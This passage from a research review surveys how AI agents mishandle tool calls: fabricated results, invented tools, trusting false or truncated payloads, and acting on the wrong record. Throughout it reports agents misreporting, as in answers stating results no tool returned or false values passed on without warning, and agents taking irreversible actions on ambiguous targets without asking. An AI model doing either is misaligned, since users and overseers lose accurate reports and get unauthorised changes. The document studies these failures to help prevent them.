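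EscapeGuard has two limits that matter for a system like the shop's. It barely reduces the rate of wrong argument values, which fell from 7.3% to 6.5% for Llama-3.1-8B across four standard benchmarks. It also needs access to the model's internals, so a company that rents a commercial model over the internet can't install it.

### Answers written before the call runs

A fault in the harness, the software that runs a model's tool calls, sometimes causes an agent to report a result that no tool returned.

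Gurram tested 13 agents on simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools in a common loop called ReAct. The model writes some reasoning and an action, receives the result, and repeats this until it writes a line that begins with "Final Answer". This harness didn't make the model stop after writing an action, so the model could go on to write a final answer in the same output. When it did, the parser, the code that reads the output, accepted the final answer and ended the run without running the action. Any result the answer gave for that action was therefore invented.

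In one of the main experiments, the nine commercial models in the study produced 469 runs without a tool call. Of these, 462 contained both an action and a final answer. A judge model classed 272 of the 469 as fabricated, and the rest included refusals and unfilled placeholders.

Fabrication rates varied widely between models. They were 0% for GPT-4o, 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, measured by a simple rule that missed about a third of the cases the judge found. Most of these models are old, so the rates are weak evidence about current ones. Every model ran in the same harness, so the differences show that fabrication also depends on the model. But changing the interface can greatly affect how often a single model calls tools. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61% of runs in this harness and in 93.5% when it used its built-in format for tool calls.

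The simulated tools don't seem to be the cause. In a smaller test on other tasks, four OpenAI models gave a confident answer without a successful tool call in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and in 11.6% of runs with real ones.

A developer can fix this fault by stopping the model's output after each action, or by rejecting outputs that contain both an action and a final answer. But ordinary scoring can hide the fault. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 63.4% when Gurram compared the wording of its answers with reference texts, because it mentioned the right city or event. It scored 5.6% when Gurram checked the tool calls and the values they returned.

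### Does training in reasoning make it worse?

Recent models often write out a chain of reasoning before they act, and developers strengthen this with reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that lead to success. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2025) found that small open models that reason more are less likely to notice that a tool is missing.

The benchmark has two tests, each with 296 requests that the agent can't fulfil. In one, the user asks for a named tool, but the agent has no tools. In the other, the agent has a single irrelevant tool, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. The correct response in both is to say that the necessary tool is missing. A judge model records a hallucination if the agent makes up a tool or misuses the irrelevant one.

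| Model | Version | No tool | Irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Standard | 34.8% | 54.7% |
| | Trained on tool use without reasoning | 41.4% | 63.6% |
| | Trained to reason, then use tools | 90.2% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning off | 4.1% | 36.2% |
| | Reasoning on | 5.4% | 56.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning off | 5.1% | 46.6% |
| | Reasoning on | 8.8% | 50.7% |

The two training runs on Qwen2.5-7B used the same data and rewards and differed only in whether the model had to reason first, so Yin and colleagues attribute most of the increase in hallucination to reasoning. But the reasoning model's score on the tool-use task also doubled, from 0.22 to 0.45, while the other model reached only 0.28. The reasoning model may hallucinate more just because it learned more thoroughly to call tools.

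Another of their experiments makes that explanation less convincing. They trained the same starting model on school mathematics problems without tools, and its tool hallucination rate still rose as training went on. They also found that the tool-trained model had become only slightly worse at following instructions in general, losing between one and three points on two standard tests.

The Qwen3 results are a cleaner comparison, because the same model runs with reasoning on and off, and they show a much smaller effect. With no tool available, turning reasoning on added four hallucinations in 296 requests for the 8B model and 11 for the 32B model. The clearest increase occurred with an irrelevant tool, and only in the 8B model. Reasoning may well contribute to tool hallucination, but the jump to 90% seems to depend on how that model was trained.

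Yin and colleagues tried two remedies on the model that hallucinated in 90.2% of the tests without a tool. Telling it not to use any tool it hadn't been given lowered the rate only to 87.5%. Training it on pairs of good and bad responses, in which the good response admitted that the tool was missing, lowered the rate to 55.8%. That training also included examples where the tool was available and refusing was the bad response, but the model's score on ordinary tool use still fell from 0.45 to 0.34.

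All these tests involve a single step and models with at most 32 billion parameters, so they don't show how often a leading model in late 2026 would invent a tool. They do show that a high score for using tools is a poor guide to whether a model will report that it lacks one. The same training that raised the model's hallucination rate to 90% also improved its score on a separate test of tool calling from 13.6 to 23.5.

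### Detecting an invention from inside the model

If a model's activations differ when it makes something up, software could use them to stop a faulty tool call before it runs. In *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026) trained a small classifier to estimate the probability that a call is wrong, meaning that the tool or arguments differ from a reference answer. The classifier reads the activations in the model's last layer at the tool's name, across the arguments and at the end of the call. This takes almost no extra time, because the model has already computed the activations.

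They tested it on three open models, mostly with tools for calculations such as loan payments and body mass index. The fourth column in the table below shows the accuracy of a detector that approves every call. The last column is for a different method, which queries the model three times and treats disagreement between the answers as a warning.

| Model | Wrong calls | Detector's accuracy | Accuracy of approving everything | Wrong calls the detector caught | Wrong calls caught by asking three times |
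|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 24% | 86% | 76% | 53% | 79% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43% | 73% | 57% | 61% | 73% |
| Qwen-7B | 17% | 74% | 83% | 62% | 45% |

The accuracy figures make the detector look better than it is. On Qwen-7B, a detector that never raised an alarm would have been right more often. About two-thirds of the real detector's alarms for that model would have held up correct calls. For each of the three models, it missed between 38% and 47% of the wrong calls. The results for GPT-OSS-20B and Llama-3.1-8B appear to cover the whole dataset, including the calls used for training, so performance on new calls could be lower.

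Qi and colleagues' classifier has the narrower task of detecting conflicts between a model's habit and the tool list. On the two models they studied most closely, it was right 86 to 87% of the time for conflicts over which tool to use and 77 to 79% of the time for conflicts over argument names. It partly reacts to unfamiliar wording, since new but recognisable names also raised its score, though much less than names that clashed with the habit. Yin and colleagues found a weaker signal in their model, where the best layers separated correct from hallucinated responses with just over 64% accuracy.

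Asking three times was more accurate overall in Healy and colleagues' tests, at 94 to 95%, and nearly all its alarms were correct. It takes several times as much computing, which may be acceptable for a refund but not for every database lookup. It also relies on a model's inventions varying between attempts. Qi and colleagues found that errors on renamed tools were most common where their habit score, which measures how often a model repeats itself, was highest. A model that writes `send_email` on all three attempts will pass the check even if the shop has no tool by that name.

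## What do agents do with bad data from a tool or connector?

An agent can pick the right tool, supply the right arguments and still get bad data back. Agents usually notice the problem when the data contains an error message, but much less often when the data looks normal.

### Kinds of bad payload

| Payload | In the refund example | What the agent could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Error | The order system times out while listing the charges | An error message |
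| Empty | The list for a paid order contains no charges | Nothing where there should be something |
| Truncated | The list stops after the first of two charges | Perhaps a broken last line, perhaps nothing |
| Redacted | The amount reads `[REDACTED]` | A placeholder instead of a value |
| Malformed | The amount reads `#Zx!!` | Unreadable text or a missing field |
| Stale | The list dates from before the second charge | An old date, if the payload includes one |
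| Well formed but false | The amount reads 84 euros instead of 48 | Only a conflict with other information |

Only the error signals a failure. An empty list may be correct, if nobody has paid for the order, or it may result from an invented argument, as in Chethan's factory.

Truncation often happens in the code between the database and the model. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) describes a production system whose agents search an archive. One search tool fetched at most 20 documents, and the code that formatted its results for the model counted only those. The archive held 4,772 matches for the year 1920, but the formatted results still opened with "Found 20 document(s)", which gave an agent no reason to search again.

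A cut can also remove the same information every time. *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window* (2026) examined a deployed system that cut tool results at 6,000 characters. It cut 3,827 of 11,189 results, and all of them came out broken. Among the cut results, one field reached the model in 99.3% of calls and another in only 4.7%, because a plain cut removes whatever comes last. Cutting by rows instead kept every field at every size. In the shop, a plain cut might keep the amount of a charge but always remove its status, which is stored further down.

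Telling the agent that a tool's result was truncated helps. *TurnCost* (2026) found that coding agents narrowed the query in 76.9% of next actions when the truncation came with guidance, compared with 44.0% when it came without guidance.

In the archive example, the database was correct and the search worked, so testing either alone would have found no fault. For this reason, *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026), an audit of the ToolUniverse tool collection, argues that a silent failure is a failure of the whole chain of agent, connecting code and tool.

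Stale data differs from other bad data because it was once correct. The benchmark *ChurnBench* (2026) calls an answer a "freshness error" if it was correct when the agent retrieved the facts but wrong by the time of evaluation. It counts these errors separately from answers that were never correct. This helps with repairs, because better reasoning won't help an agent whose copy of an order is an hour out of date.

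### Payloads without a usable answer

Sethi and colleagues built their benchmark around cases where the payload doesn't contain the answer. Each of its 1,024 items asks for an exact value, such as an account balance, that only one tool can supply. The items cover 16 fictional internal systems and eight types of failure. The model had to call the tool, and every retry returned the same unusable payload, so the only honest response was to report the failure.

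The main results cover the 688 items in which the tool's description matched the question. The table shows how often Gemini 2.5 Flash answered dishonestly. Each figure is based on 86 items. The deployment prompt instructs the model to base its answer on the value the tool returns, and the neutral prompt omits this instruction.

| Failure | Neutral prompt | Deployment prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Redacted value | 30.2% | 45.3% |
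| Corrupted value | 16.3% | 23.3% |
| Stale or expired value | 7.0% | 18.6% |
| Required field missing | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| Empty result | 5.8% | 8.1% |
| Truncated before the value | 8.1% | 3.5% |
| Server error (signalled) | 1.2% | 0% |
| Timeout (signalled) | 1.2% | 0% |
| All items | 10.2% | 14.1% |

The model did worst when the returned data had a value where the answer should be, even a useless one. Sethi and colleagues also count it as fabrication when the model passes on the useless value as the answer, for example "The current balance is #Zx!!". Most customers would notice the error, so the 45.3% figure overstates the harm in a chat with a person. Another specialist agent that receives the same sentence in a handoff might not react to it.

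Truncation is probably most dangerous when enough data remains to calculate something, such as a total from half a sales table. Sethi and colleagues cut the payload before the requested value, which left an obvious gap. This may explain their low rate for truncation, when Kaynar and colleagues found that truncated data often led to wrong answers.

Developers often build agents on frameworks that come with their own system prompts. Sethi and colleagues read the prompts of nine such frameworks and found that none specified what the model should do when a tool fails. They then tested three of the prompts. The dishonest rate was 24.7% with CrewAI's, which most firmly instructs the model to give a final answer, 13.4% with LlamaIndex's and 12.1% with smolagents'. They tested smolagents in a live loop and the other two on recorded calls, so small differences between these rates mean little.

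A short addition to the prompt cut the dishonest rate from 14.10% to 0.87%, with 92 items improving and one getting worse. It requires the model to write either `retrieval_status: OK` or `retrieval_status: FAILED` before answering, and to choose `FAILED` whenever the tool did not return a usable value. Adding an instruction to verify the payload, without naming a failure state, cut the rate only to 6.54%. Replacing the instruction to rely on the tool with one to verify its output cut it to 4.51%.

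Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs a permitted alternative to answering. That is plausible, but their addition to the prompt also lists kinds of bad payload, such as nulls and redacted placeholders, and this list may account for some of the effect. The addition worked less well with the frameworks' own prompts. The rate fell from 28.3% to 6.1% with CrewAI's prompt on the half of the systems set aside for testing, and from 12.1% to 5.8% with smolagents'.

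The orchestrator can also read the status line with ordinary code and hold back a handoff marked `FAILED`. More than 99% of the answers with that mark were honest. Of the answers without a status line, 46 to 49% contained fabrications, so an orchestrator should treat a missing line as a failure too.

Every payload in the benchmark was unusable, so these results don't show how often the status line would make a model reject good data. A shop would want to measure that before sending every `FAILED` case to its staff. The detailed results also come from a single model, and a larger model from the same family judged the answers. Three other models fabricated more under the deployment prompt than under the neutral one, by 6 to 17 percentage points, so at least the effect of the prompt isn't limited to Gemini. A more basic limit of the status line is that a model can write `FAILED` only if it recognises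 that the value is unusable, and an amount of 84 euros looks usable.

### Noticing a fault during a longer task

*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (Kraishan, 2026) tested whether agents notice a wrong value during a multi-step task. The 24 tasks used simulated systems such as a file store, a trading interface and a travel-booking service. Kraishan injected one of four faults into each run and let later calls work normally. Three of the faults, a timeout, a missing tool and a renamed argument, produced an error message. The fourth was a plausible wrong value, such as a number shifted by 20 to 60% or a list with one item missing.

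Six models completed 1,920 runs, including runs without a fault. A judge model read what the agent wrote after the affected call and decided whether the agent had treated the result as a problem.

| Fault | Agent reported a problem | Final state matched a fault-free run |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.8% | 63.3% |
| Timeout | 91.6% | 59.6% |
| Missing tool | 91.2% | 39.9% |
| Renamed argument | 91.2% | 59.2% |
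| Plausible wrong value | 58.8% | 60.4% |

Agents reported a problem in 91.3% of runs with an error message and in 58.8% of runs with a wrong value. But they also reported one in 26.8% of fault-free runs in which the call had succeeded, so they would have reported a problem in some of the wrong-value runs anyway. If false alarms are equally common in all runs, agents noticed about 44% of the wrong values and 88% of the error messages.

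The three visible faults call for different responses, yet agents noticed them almost equally often. Kraishan attributes this to agents reacting to the error message and paying less attention to the content of a result. In one pair of models, Kraishan added an instruction to check after every call whether the result was as expected. The detection rate for wrong values barely changed, going from 60.6% to 59.6%.

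The last column shows how often runs recovered, meaning that the simulated system ended in the same state as in a fault-free run by the same model. The first row is the baseline. Models choose their words partly at random, so even two fault-free runs of the same task ended in the same state only 63.3% of the time. With a wrong value, 60.4% of runs recovered. That difference of about three percentage points is within chance. Only a missing tool clearly reduced recovery.

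Even so, the result for wrong values is not very reassuring, because the measure compares the state of the systems and ignores what the agent tells the user. If an order specialist misreads the charges and reports no duplicate, the order system is still in the correct state, but the customer doesn't get the money back.

Noticing an error also doesn't guarantee recovery. *AgentRobustBench* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 mostly small models by making their first tool call fail with a visible error, such as a timeout. A model could earn full credit by repeating the correct call, but accuracy still fell by roughly 30%.

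The six models Kraishan tested formed three pairs, each with a reasoning model and an ordinary model from the same family (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek or Qwen3). The reasoning models reported problems 9.3 points less often than the ordinary models but changed their next action 10.4 points more often. Recovery was about the same. Three pairs are too few to show that reasoning models are generally weaker. Qwen3 had by far the largest drop in reporting, and DeepSeek's reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as plain text, so they never ran.

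### False values that look plausible

An agent that passes on a false value from a tool may have had no better information. Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) therefore use two measures in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*. The adoption rate is the share of runs in which the agent used false content in its final answer, counting only runs in which that content reached it. The override rate is calculated the same way, but only for questions that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. If an agent can work out that two charges of 48 euros make 96, but reports 105.60 because a faulty calculator returned it, the run counts toward both rates.

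They tested 14 models with three tools. In web search, another model rewrote the results for 418 factual questions to support a wrong answer, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. The second tool was a sub-agent, a model that summarised a document for the main agent, and one of the main claims in its summary was false. The third was a code executor for 300 arithmetic problems, whose output *o* became

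*o′ = s · o · r^d*, with *r = 1 + p/100*.

The size of the error is *p*, which is between 1 and 100 in the plausible version. The exponent *d* makes the number larger if it is +1 and smaller if it is −1, while *s* keeps the number's sign if it is +1 and reverses it if it is −1. With *p* = 10 and both *d* and *s* at +1, 96 becomes 105.6.

| Tool | Correct without the tool | Adoption rate | Override rate |
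|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 56.4% |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 26.8% |
| Code executor | 85.3% | 35.5% | 33.5% |

The search figures overstate how badly the agents behaved. A model should trust a search over its memory when the question is who holds an office today, and in this experiment every relevant result supported the same false answer. The models accordingly adopted the false answer more often for fast-changing facts (76.6%) than for facts that never change (59.7%). But the override rate was still 53.9% for facts that never change. All 14 models could name Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several named a monkey, Albert II, after reading the altered results.

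Arithmetic is a clearer test, because the models could do most of the problems themselves. The four GPT models solved 85 to 94% of them without the tool, yet adopted the tool's false output on 49 to 60% of the problems they could solve. Gemini 3.7 Flash did so on 7% and Muse-Glimmer-30B on 5%, so a model can learn to reject false output. Models adopted errors that kept the sign of the number much more often than errors that reversed it (56% against 15%).

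Six models adopted the false numbers in 40.2% of cases when they came from the executor tool, but in only 1.8% when the user supplied the same numbers in a message. Part of this difference may come from the prompts, since the one for the executor runs told the model to use the tool, while the other told it to solve the problem itself. Still, a test that pastes false data into a prompt may badly underestimate how much false data an agent will accept from a tool.

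Yang and colleagues gave 90 of the search questions to four stronger models. These models accepted bad data from search less often, but still too often to be relied on.

| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

The override rates are based on few questions and one attempt without the tool. The 95% confidence interval for Claude Sonnet 5 is 14% to 55%, which is too wide to rank the models from the table. The leading laboratories have since released stronger models.

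An agent that uses two tools can get false data from either one. In 54 tasks, six models had to look up a literary fact, find the matching number in a table and use it in a calculation. They got 98 to 99% right when the data they received was correct. When both the fact and the calculation result were false, they got 26% right if the fact came from a sub-agent and 20% if it came from a search.

The test closest to a system of specialists used long documents. A sub-agent read each document and wrote a report, and the main agent used the report to answer a multiple-choice question without seeing the document. When one decisive sentence in the report was false, seven models gave the false answer 94.7% of the time. They depended on the report, since they got only 40% right without one. The payments specialist is in the same position if it can't query the order system. The override rate was 91.9%,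 but some of the answers that the models got right on their own were probably guesses, since each question had only four options.

Agents rarely warned the user. Across search and arithmetic, 4.2% of answers containing false content included a warning, and Muse-Glimmer-30B wrote two-thirds of those warnings. Some agents had evidently noticed the problem. When two Qwen reasoning models adopted a false arithmetic result, their reasoning contained a mention of a conflict in 88 to 96% of runs and the correct value in 64 to 73%. The conflict figures include remarks about rounding and formatting, so the correct values are stronger evidence that the models noticed the error.

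This complicates Kraishan's finding about reasoning models. Kraishan counted a fault as noticed only if the agent mentioned it, so a model that noticed a fault but didn't mention it was counted as having missed it. And in Yang and colleagues' tests, the Qwen models adopted plausible false content less often with reasoning, for all three tools. In arithmetic, the rate for the largest Qwen model was 37.9% without reasoning and 19.2% with it.

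### Prompts, labels and training

Yang and colleagues also tried to lower the adoption rate. They gave six models one of three instructions: compare the payload with what you already know, verify a conflicting payload with a different follow-up call, or disclose any conflict to the user.

| Instruction | Search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| Compare | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
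| Verify | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| Disclose | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

Comparing worked best overall but also made the models less likely to rely on correct payloads. Accuracy with correct data fell from 94.2% to 90.9% in search and from 68.1% to 63.7% with the sub-agent. Nearly all of the loss in search came from one model, Qwen3-30B, so a developer using a different model might not see it. Yang and colleagues recommend verifying, which left accuracy with correct data about the same. The benefit of verifying varied a lot between models. In arithmetic, it cut GPT-5.4-nano's adoption rate from 60% to 31% but made no difference to Gemma-4-31B's.

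Verification had little chance of succeeding in the experiment because the sub-agent returned the same text however often the agent asked, the executor applied the same false factor to every calculation on a problem, and new searches also returned altered results. A faulty connector often behaves like this in practice, because it stays faulty until someone repairs it. To check a suspicious charge, the order specialist would do better to query the payment service than to ask the order system again.

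Reliability labels helped slightly. When the researchers marked every search result as having low reliability and told the models to take that into account, the adoption rate fell from 75.4% to 70.3%. With a high-reliability label, it was 74.9%. The labels had no clear effect without the instruction to consider them, so a warning attached to a payload is unlikely to do much by itself.

Training was less successful. The best of four common methods lowered adoption of bad data by at most 4.7 points, and it also reduced accuracy with correct data by 1.7 points. Other methods raised adoption in some models.

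The models' activations seem to contain the information needed to do better. In arithmetic, a simple classifier that read them distinguished accepted correct outputs from accepted false ones with scores of at least 0.993, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yang and colleagues then shifted the activations in the direction associated with false outputs. A small shift lowered Qwen3-30B's adoption rate from 58% to 45% on 100 problems and raised its accuracy from 23% to 29%. A large shift cut its accuracy when tool outputs were correct from 100% to 10%. In two other models, lower adoption didn't bring a similar gain in accuracy.

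### When agents check, is it the checking that helps?

A small study of mathematics problems had more hopeful results. In *When Tools Lie*, Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi (2026) gave 31 problems to Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 and replaced at most one tool result per run with a plausible false one. They compared four policies, and the table shows the share of correct final answers after a false result.

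| Policy | Haiku 4.5 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| No checking step | 72.4% | 81.5% |
| Mandatory reconsideration before the final answer | 100% | 100% |
| Optional review by a fresh copy of the model | 79.3% | 80.0% |
| Optional check by a different method | 79.3% | 84.6% |

Jegatheesan and Lihinikaduarachchi explain the gap by how often the agents checked. If *C* means that the agent checked in some way and *S* that it succeeded, then

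*Pr(S) = Pr(C) · Pr(S | C) + Pr(not C) · Pr(S | not C)*.

With the optional reviewer, agents checked in 68.5% of runs. They were right in all of those runs and in 35.3% of the runs where they didn't check. The formula gives an overall success rate of 0.685 × 1 + 0.315 × 0.353, or about 80%. Across both optional policies, agents were right in 76 of 78 runs with a check and in 12 of 31 without one.

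Checking might not have rescued most of the other 19 runs. The agents decided for themselves when to check, and they may have done so mainly when the error was easy to see. In one of the study's examples, a tool returned a single solution to a quadratic equation, and Haiku noted that such equations usually have two. An agent that already suspects an error is more likely to reach the right answer. The runs without a check probably contain more of the subtle errors, which a check might also have missed.

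The faults were also easy to escape because each one occurred only once. An agent could get the correct value by repeating the same call, as 11 of the 55 agents under the mandatory policy did. *When Tools Silently Lie* (2026) found in its data analysis tests that retrying was a strong defence against a one-off fault. When the fault persisted, agents still adopted wrong answers even after checking. One of the paper's examples is a sales figure attached to the wrong store, which is similar to a charge attached to the wrong customer.

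The comparison between mandatory reconsideration and no checking step is sounder, because the researchers imposed the policy and used the same problems. Reconsideration clearly helped Haiku and probably helped Sonnet, though Sonnet's sample was too small to be sure. Even in this comparison, tool checks may not have caused the improvement. In five of the runs under the mandatory policy, the model made no further tool call and still got the right answer. These problems were easy enough to solve without tools, but a payments specialist can't find out how many times a card was charged just by reasoning.

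### Diagnosing a fault as the data arrives

*ToolRobustBench* (Zheng, Wu and Chang, 2026) disturbed single tool calls at different points and recorded the first step that failed. Seven models succeeded in 97.9% of undisturbed cases. Success fell to 91.8% when the researchers altered tool names and descriptions, 77.3% when they made the request less clear, 68.8% with faults during execution, and 45.5% with faults in the returned data. Almost none of the failures with faulty returned data began at an earlier step, so the models had typically called the right tool and then misread what it returned.

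Success was lowest, at 14.2%, when evidence was missing. This was partly because the model had to recover the original answer from what was left, so an honest report that the data was missing counted as a failure. Sethi and colleagues would have counted that report as the right response. A human who examined 60 of these cases judged the answer at least partly recoverable in 68% of them, but in only 35% of the most heavily damaged ones. Zheng and colleagues recommend that tools report where their data came from and how fresh it is, along with a machine-readable status.

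Xu, Pedersen and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness Analysis of Agentic AI to Inconsistent and Incomplete Tool Responses*, looked for signs of a fault in the model's own probabilities. They separate incomplete payloads, which call for another attempt, from inconsistent ones, which look fine but conflict with something else and call for an independent source. Their measure is how surprising the model finds a payload *x*, averaged over its tokens:

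*S_k(x) = −(1/|x|) · log P(x | c_k)*.

For *S_0*, the model sees only the tool's schema. For *S_1*, it also sees the conversation and earlier results. The difference *G = S_1 − S_0* is normally negative, because the conversation makes a correct payload easier to predict. A payload that contradicts the conversation should raise *G*.

Xu and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B on customer-service tasks for an online shop. They replaced the result of an order lookup with an error message, a false but permitted order status, or a valid payment-method number that belonged to someone else. The error message raised *S_0* in all 53 cases, so the schema alone exposed it. The wrong payment number raised *G* in 30 of the 31 cases where the correct number had already appeared, and in none of the six where it hadn't. The false status produced no consistent signal, since the model would have had to infer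 the contradiction from the customer's description or the shop's rules.

This is a problem for specialists that work from short handoffs. If the order specialist leaves the correct payment number out of its handoff, nothing in the payments specialist's context contradicts a wrong number, so a detector of this kind would miss it.

The faults also led the model to prefer different next steps. After the error message, its preferred action changed at 28 points in the tasks, and at 16 of them it switched to reading the data again. After the false order status, its preferred action changed at 15 points, never to rereading, and at nine of them to an action that would change a record. Xu and colleagues measured these preferences along a fixed sequence of steps, so the results don't show how many orders a live agent would have altered. But a false status can make a forbidden action look permitted.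 For example, an agent that reads a false "delivered" status may start a return for an order that hasn't arrived.

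## Why do agents act on the wrong record, user or environment?

In wrong-context execution, an agent chooses the right tool, gives it real arguments and relies on accurate data, but still changes something it should have left alone. This failure takes four forms.

| Form | In the refund example | What is correct about it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong record | Refunds a charge to another customer with the same name | The account and the charge both exist |
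| Wrong user's data or authority | Pays in store credit because an earlier customer preferred it, or logs in with that customer's password | The preference and the password are genuine |
| Wrong environment | Sends the refund to the test payment service | The service accepts the call and confirms it |
| Outdated state | Refunds a charge that a member of staff refunded ten minutes ago | The charge was still refundable when the order specialist looked it up |

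All four of these calls would pass a schema check. A payment service might refuse the last one, but the other three would appear in the logs as successes.

Tests that check only whether an agent chose the right tool miss these errors. *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (Suresh Babu and Indukuri, 2026) tested five models on 60 office tasks such as "email Alex about the launch", often with several plausible targets. With four ordinary methods of tool use, the models never chose the wrong tool, but they acted on the wrong person, document or event in 24 to 26% of runs.

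Part of that figure comes from the set-up. The four methods required the agent to act rather than ask, and about one task in twelve had no right answer because the request fitted several targets equally well. Those tasks account for roughly a third of the errors. Most of the remaining errors came from calendar tasks, in which agents nearly always picked a plausible but wrong event. Two further methods, which let the agent hold back when it was unsure, produced no wrong targets but completed only 26% and 32% of the tasks, compared with about 74% for the first four. An agent needs a rule for when acting is justified, because it can avoid every wrong target by rarely acting.

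### When an agent may act

Zhao and colleagues derive such a rule from presupposition theory, the branch of linguistics that studies what a sentence takes for granted. "Cancel the flight reservation for Sophia Silva" assumes that exactly one reservation fits the description. A listener normally accepts this kind of assumption unless someone objects. For an agent, a tool result that contradicts the assumption can serve as the objection.

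Let Π(*u*) be the claims that an instruction *u* rests on, and let *σ* be the agent's evidence, meaning all the states of the world that fit what it has observed. Each claim *φ* is also a set of states, the ones in which it is true. An action *a* is licensed if every claim in Π(*u*) meets at least one of these conditions:

- **Settled** (*σ ⊆ φ*): the claim is true in every state that fits the evidence. A search that lists all matches and returns one reservation settles the claim that only one exists.
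- **Resolved** (*φ ∈ Q_a ∩ V_a*): the agent put the open question to the user (*Q_a*), and the user decided it in favour of the action or authorised the action anyway (*V_a*).
- **Disclosed** (*φ ∈ D_a*): the agent told the user about the doubt while the action could still be undone.

Suppose the shop in the refund example has two customers called Marta Weiss with the same postcode, and one of them writes in about a double charge. Her request rests on the claims that only one customer has her name and postcode and that this customer has a duplicate charge. If the search returns both accounts, or one account and a count of two matches, the first claim is false. The account specialist then has to act before anyone issues a refund.

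The agent can ask Marta for an order number, and her answer resolves the claim. It can also open both accounts. If the order data is complete and only one account has an order with two charges, that account is hers, but the agent has then also read a stranger's orders. Disclosure is little use here because a shop can't easily take back money that has reached a customer's card.

If the search returns only the first match, the agent can't confirm that it has the right Marta Weiss, even when the shop has only one. The rule then requires the agent to ask every time.

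### Why a hidden match defeats any agent

Asking every customer for more details is tedious, but Zhao and colleagues prove that even a cleverer agent can't ask only when there are two matching records if its tools show the same thing whether there are one or two.

Take two worlds that are identical except that the shop has one Marta Weiss in the first and two in the second. The agent starts with the same instruction in both, so its first move has the same probabilities in both. If it searches, it gets the same result, so its next move also has the same probabilities. This continues for as long as the agent only reads data. Write *π* for the agent's policy, which covers the model, the prompt and any added check, and *α* for the probability that the agent acts before asking the user anything. Then

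*α₁(π) = α₂(π)*.

In practice the two worlds may differ slightly, for example in the account number the search returns. The probabilities can then differ by at most *ε*, the total variation distance between the two sets of transcripts. This distance is the largest difference between the two worlds in the probability of any group of transcripts.

The result holds for every policy, so it also limits what a warning in the prompt can do. A warning that makes the agent stop in half the cases with two customers must also make it stop in half the cases with one customer.

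The same argument applies to handoffs. The payments specialist receives a customer number and a charge number. If the handoff doesn't mention that the search found two accounts, the payments specialist can't tell whether the account specialist identified the customer or took the first match. A more capable model in the payments role couldn't tell from that message either.

### Hidden, counted and listed matches

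A tool can reveal a second record in several ways, and Zhao and colleagues tested how much each one helps. They wrote 16 requests like the one about Sophia Silva. Each agent had a search tool, a tool for opening a record and one irreversible action, and its prompt stated only its role. The table shows how often agents acted without asking. The earlier agents are 36 models from many suppliers, and the newest are Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra.

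| What exists and what the search returns | Earlier agents | Newest models |
|---|---|---|
| One match exists, and the search returns it | 80% | 96–100% |
| Two exist, and the search returns the first | 79% | 93–100% |
| The same, and the tool's description mentions the limit | 84% | 38–81% |
| The same, with a note that others may match | 79% | 3–14% |
| The same, with a count of two | 54% | 0% |
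| Two exist, and the search lists both | 20% | 0% |

When the second match was hidden, all the models acted about as often as when there was only one match, as the argument predicts. The newest models were just as easy to mislead as the earlier ones.

The note made the newest models cautious whether there were one or two records. With the note, they acted in 4 to 13% of runs when only one record existed, almost the same range as with two. They could detect that something might be missing, but they had no way to check.

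A count of two refutes the user's assumption as fully as a list of both records does, but it stopped far fewer of the earlier agents. Most of these agents could report the count when asked directly, and several mentioned it in their reasoning just before they acted, but they usually didn't open the second record. Agents rarely acted in runs where they opened it, but they acted in about three quarters of the runs where they didn't.

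The agents chose whether to open the record, so this comparison alone doesn't show that opening it prevents mistakes. A test with gpt-oss-120b is more convincing because the researchers set how much the model reasoned. Raising the reasoning effort from low to high increased the share of runs in which it opened the second record from 8% to 95%, and reduced the share in which it acted from 95% to 3%. It still acted almost every time when only one record existed, so the extra reasoning didn't just make it less likely to act in general. The newest models opened a counted second record every time.

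What the user says also affects whether agents act, but not always helpfully. In a second group of tasks, the user asked for an action and gave a false reason for it, such as "Delete the folder 'Q3 Drafts'. It is empty", when the search showed one item in the folder. Among 27 earlier agents that acted reliably when the claim was true, the false claim cut the rate of acting from 67% to 28%, apparently because it prompted them to check. But when the user added "There is only one" to a request that fitted two records, the rate rose from 65% to 78% among 18 reliable agents, even though the search returned a count of two. Zhao and colleagues suggest that earlier agents test claims about the record they are about to change and accept claims about any other record. A customer who adds "I only have one account with you" could therefore make such an agent less careful.

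The exact rates depend on the prompt, which was very short. Adding a line that told agents to act only within what the user's words authorised reduced how often they acted when the match count was two, from 54% to 9%. But with that line, 16 of the 36 agents acted in at most a quarter of runs with a single clear match, which would make them nearly useless for routine requests.

Making an action reversible didn't solve the problem either. When thirteen earlier agents ran some of the tasks with an undo tool, those that had previously held back acted more often. Acting would have been acceptable if they had told the user about the second match, but 11 of the 12 agents that acted after seeing a count told the user in at most half of those runs.

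### Two customers with one name

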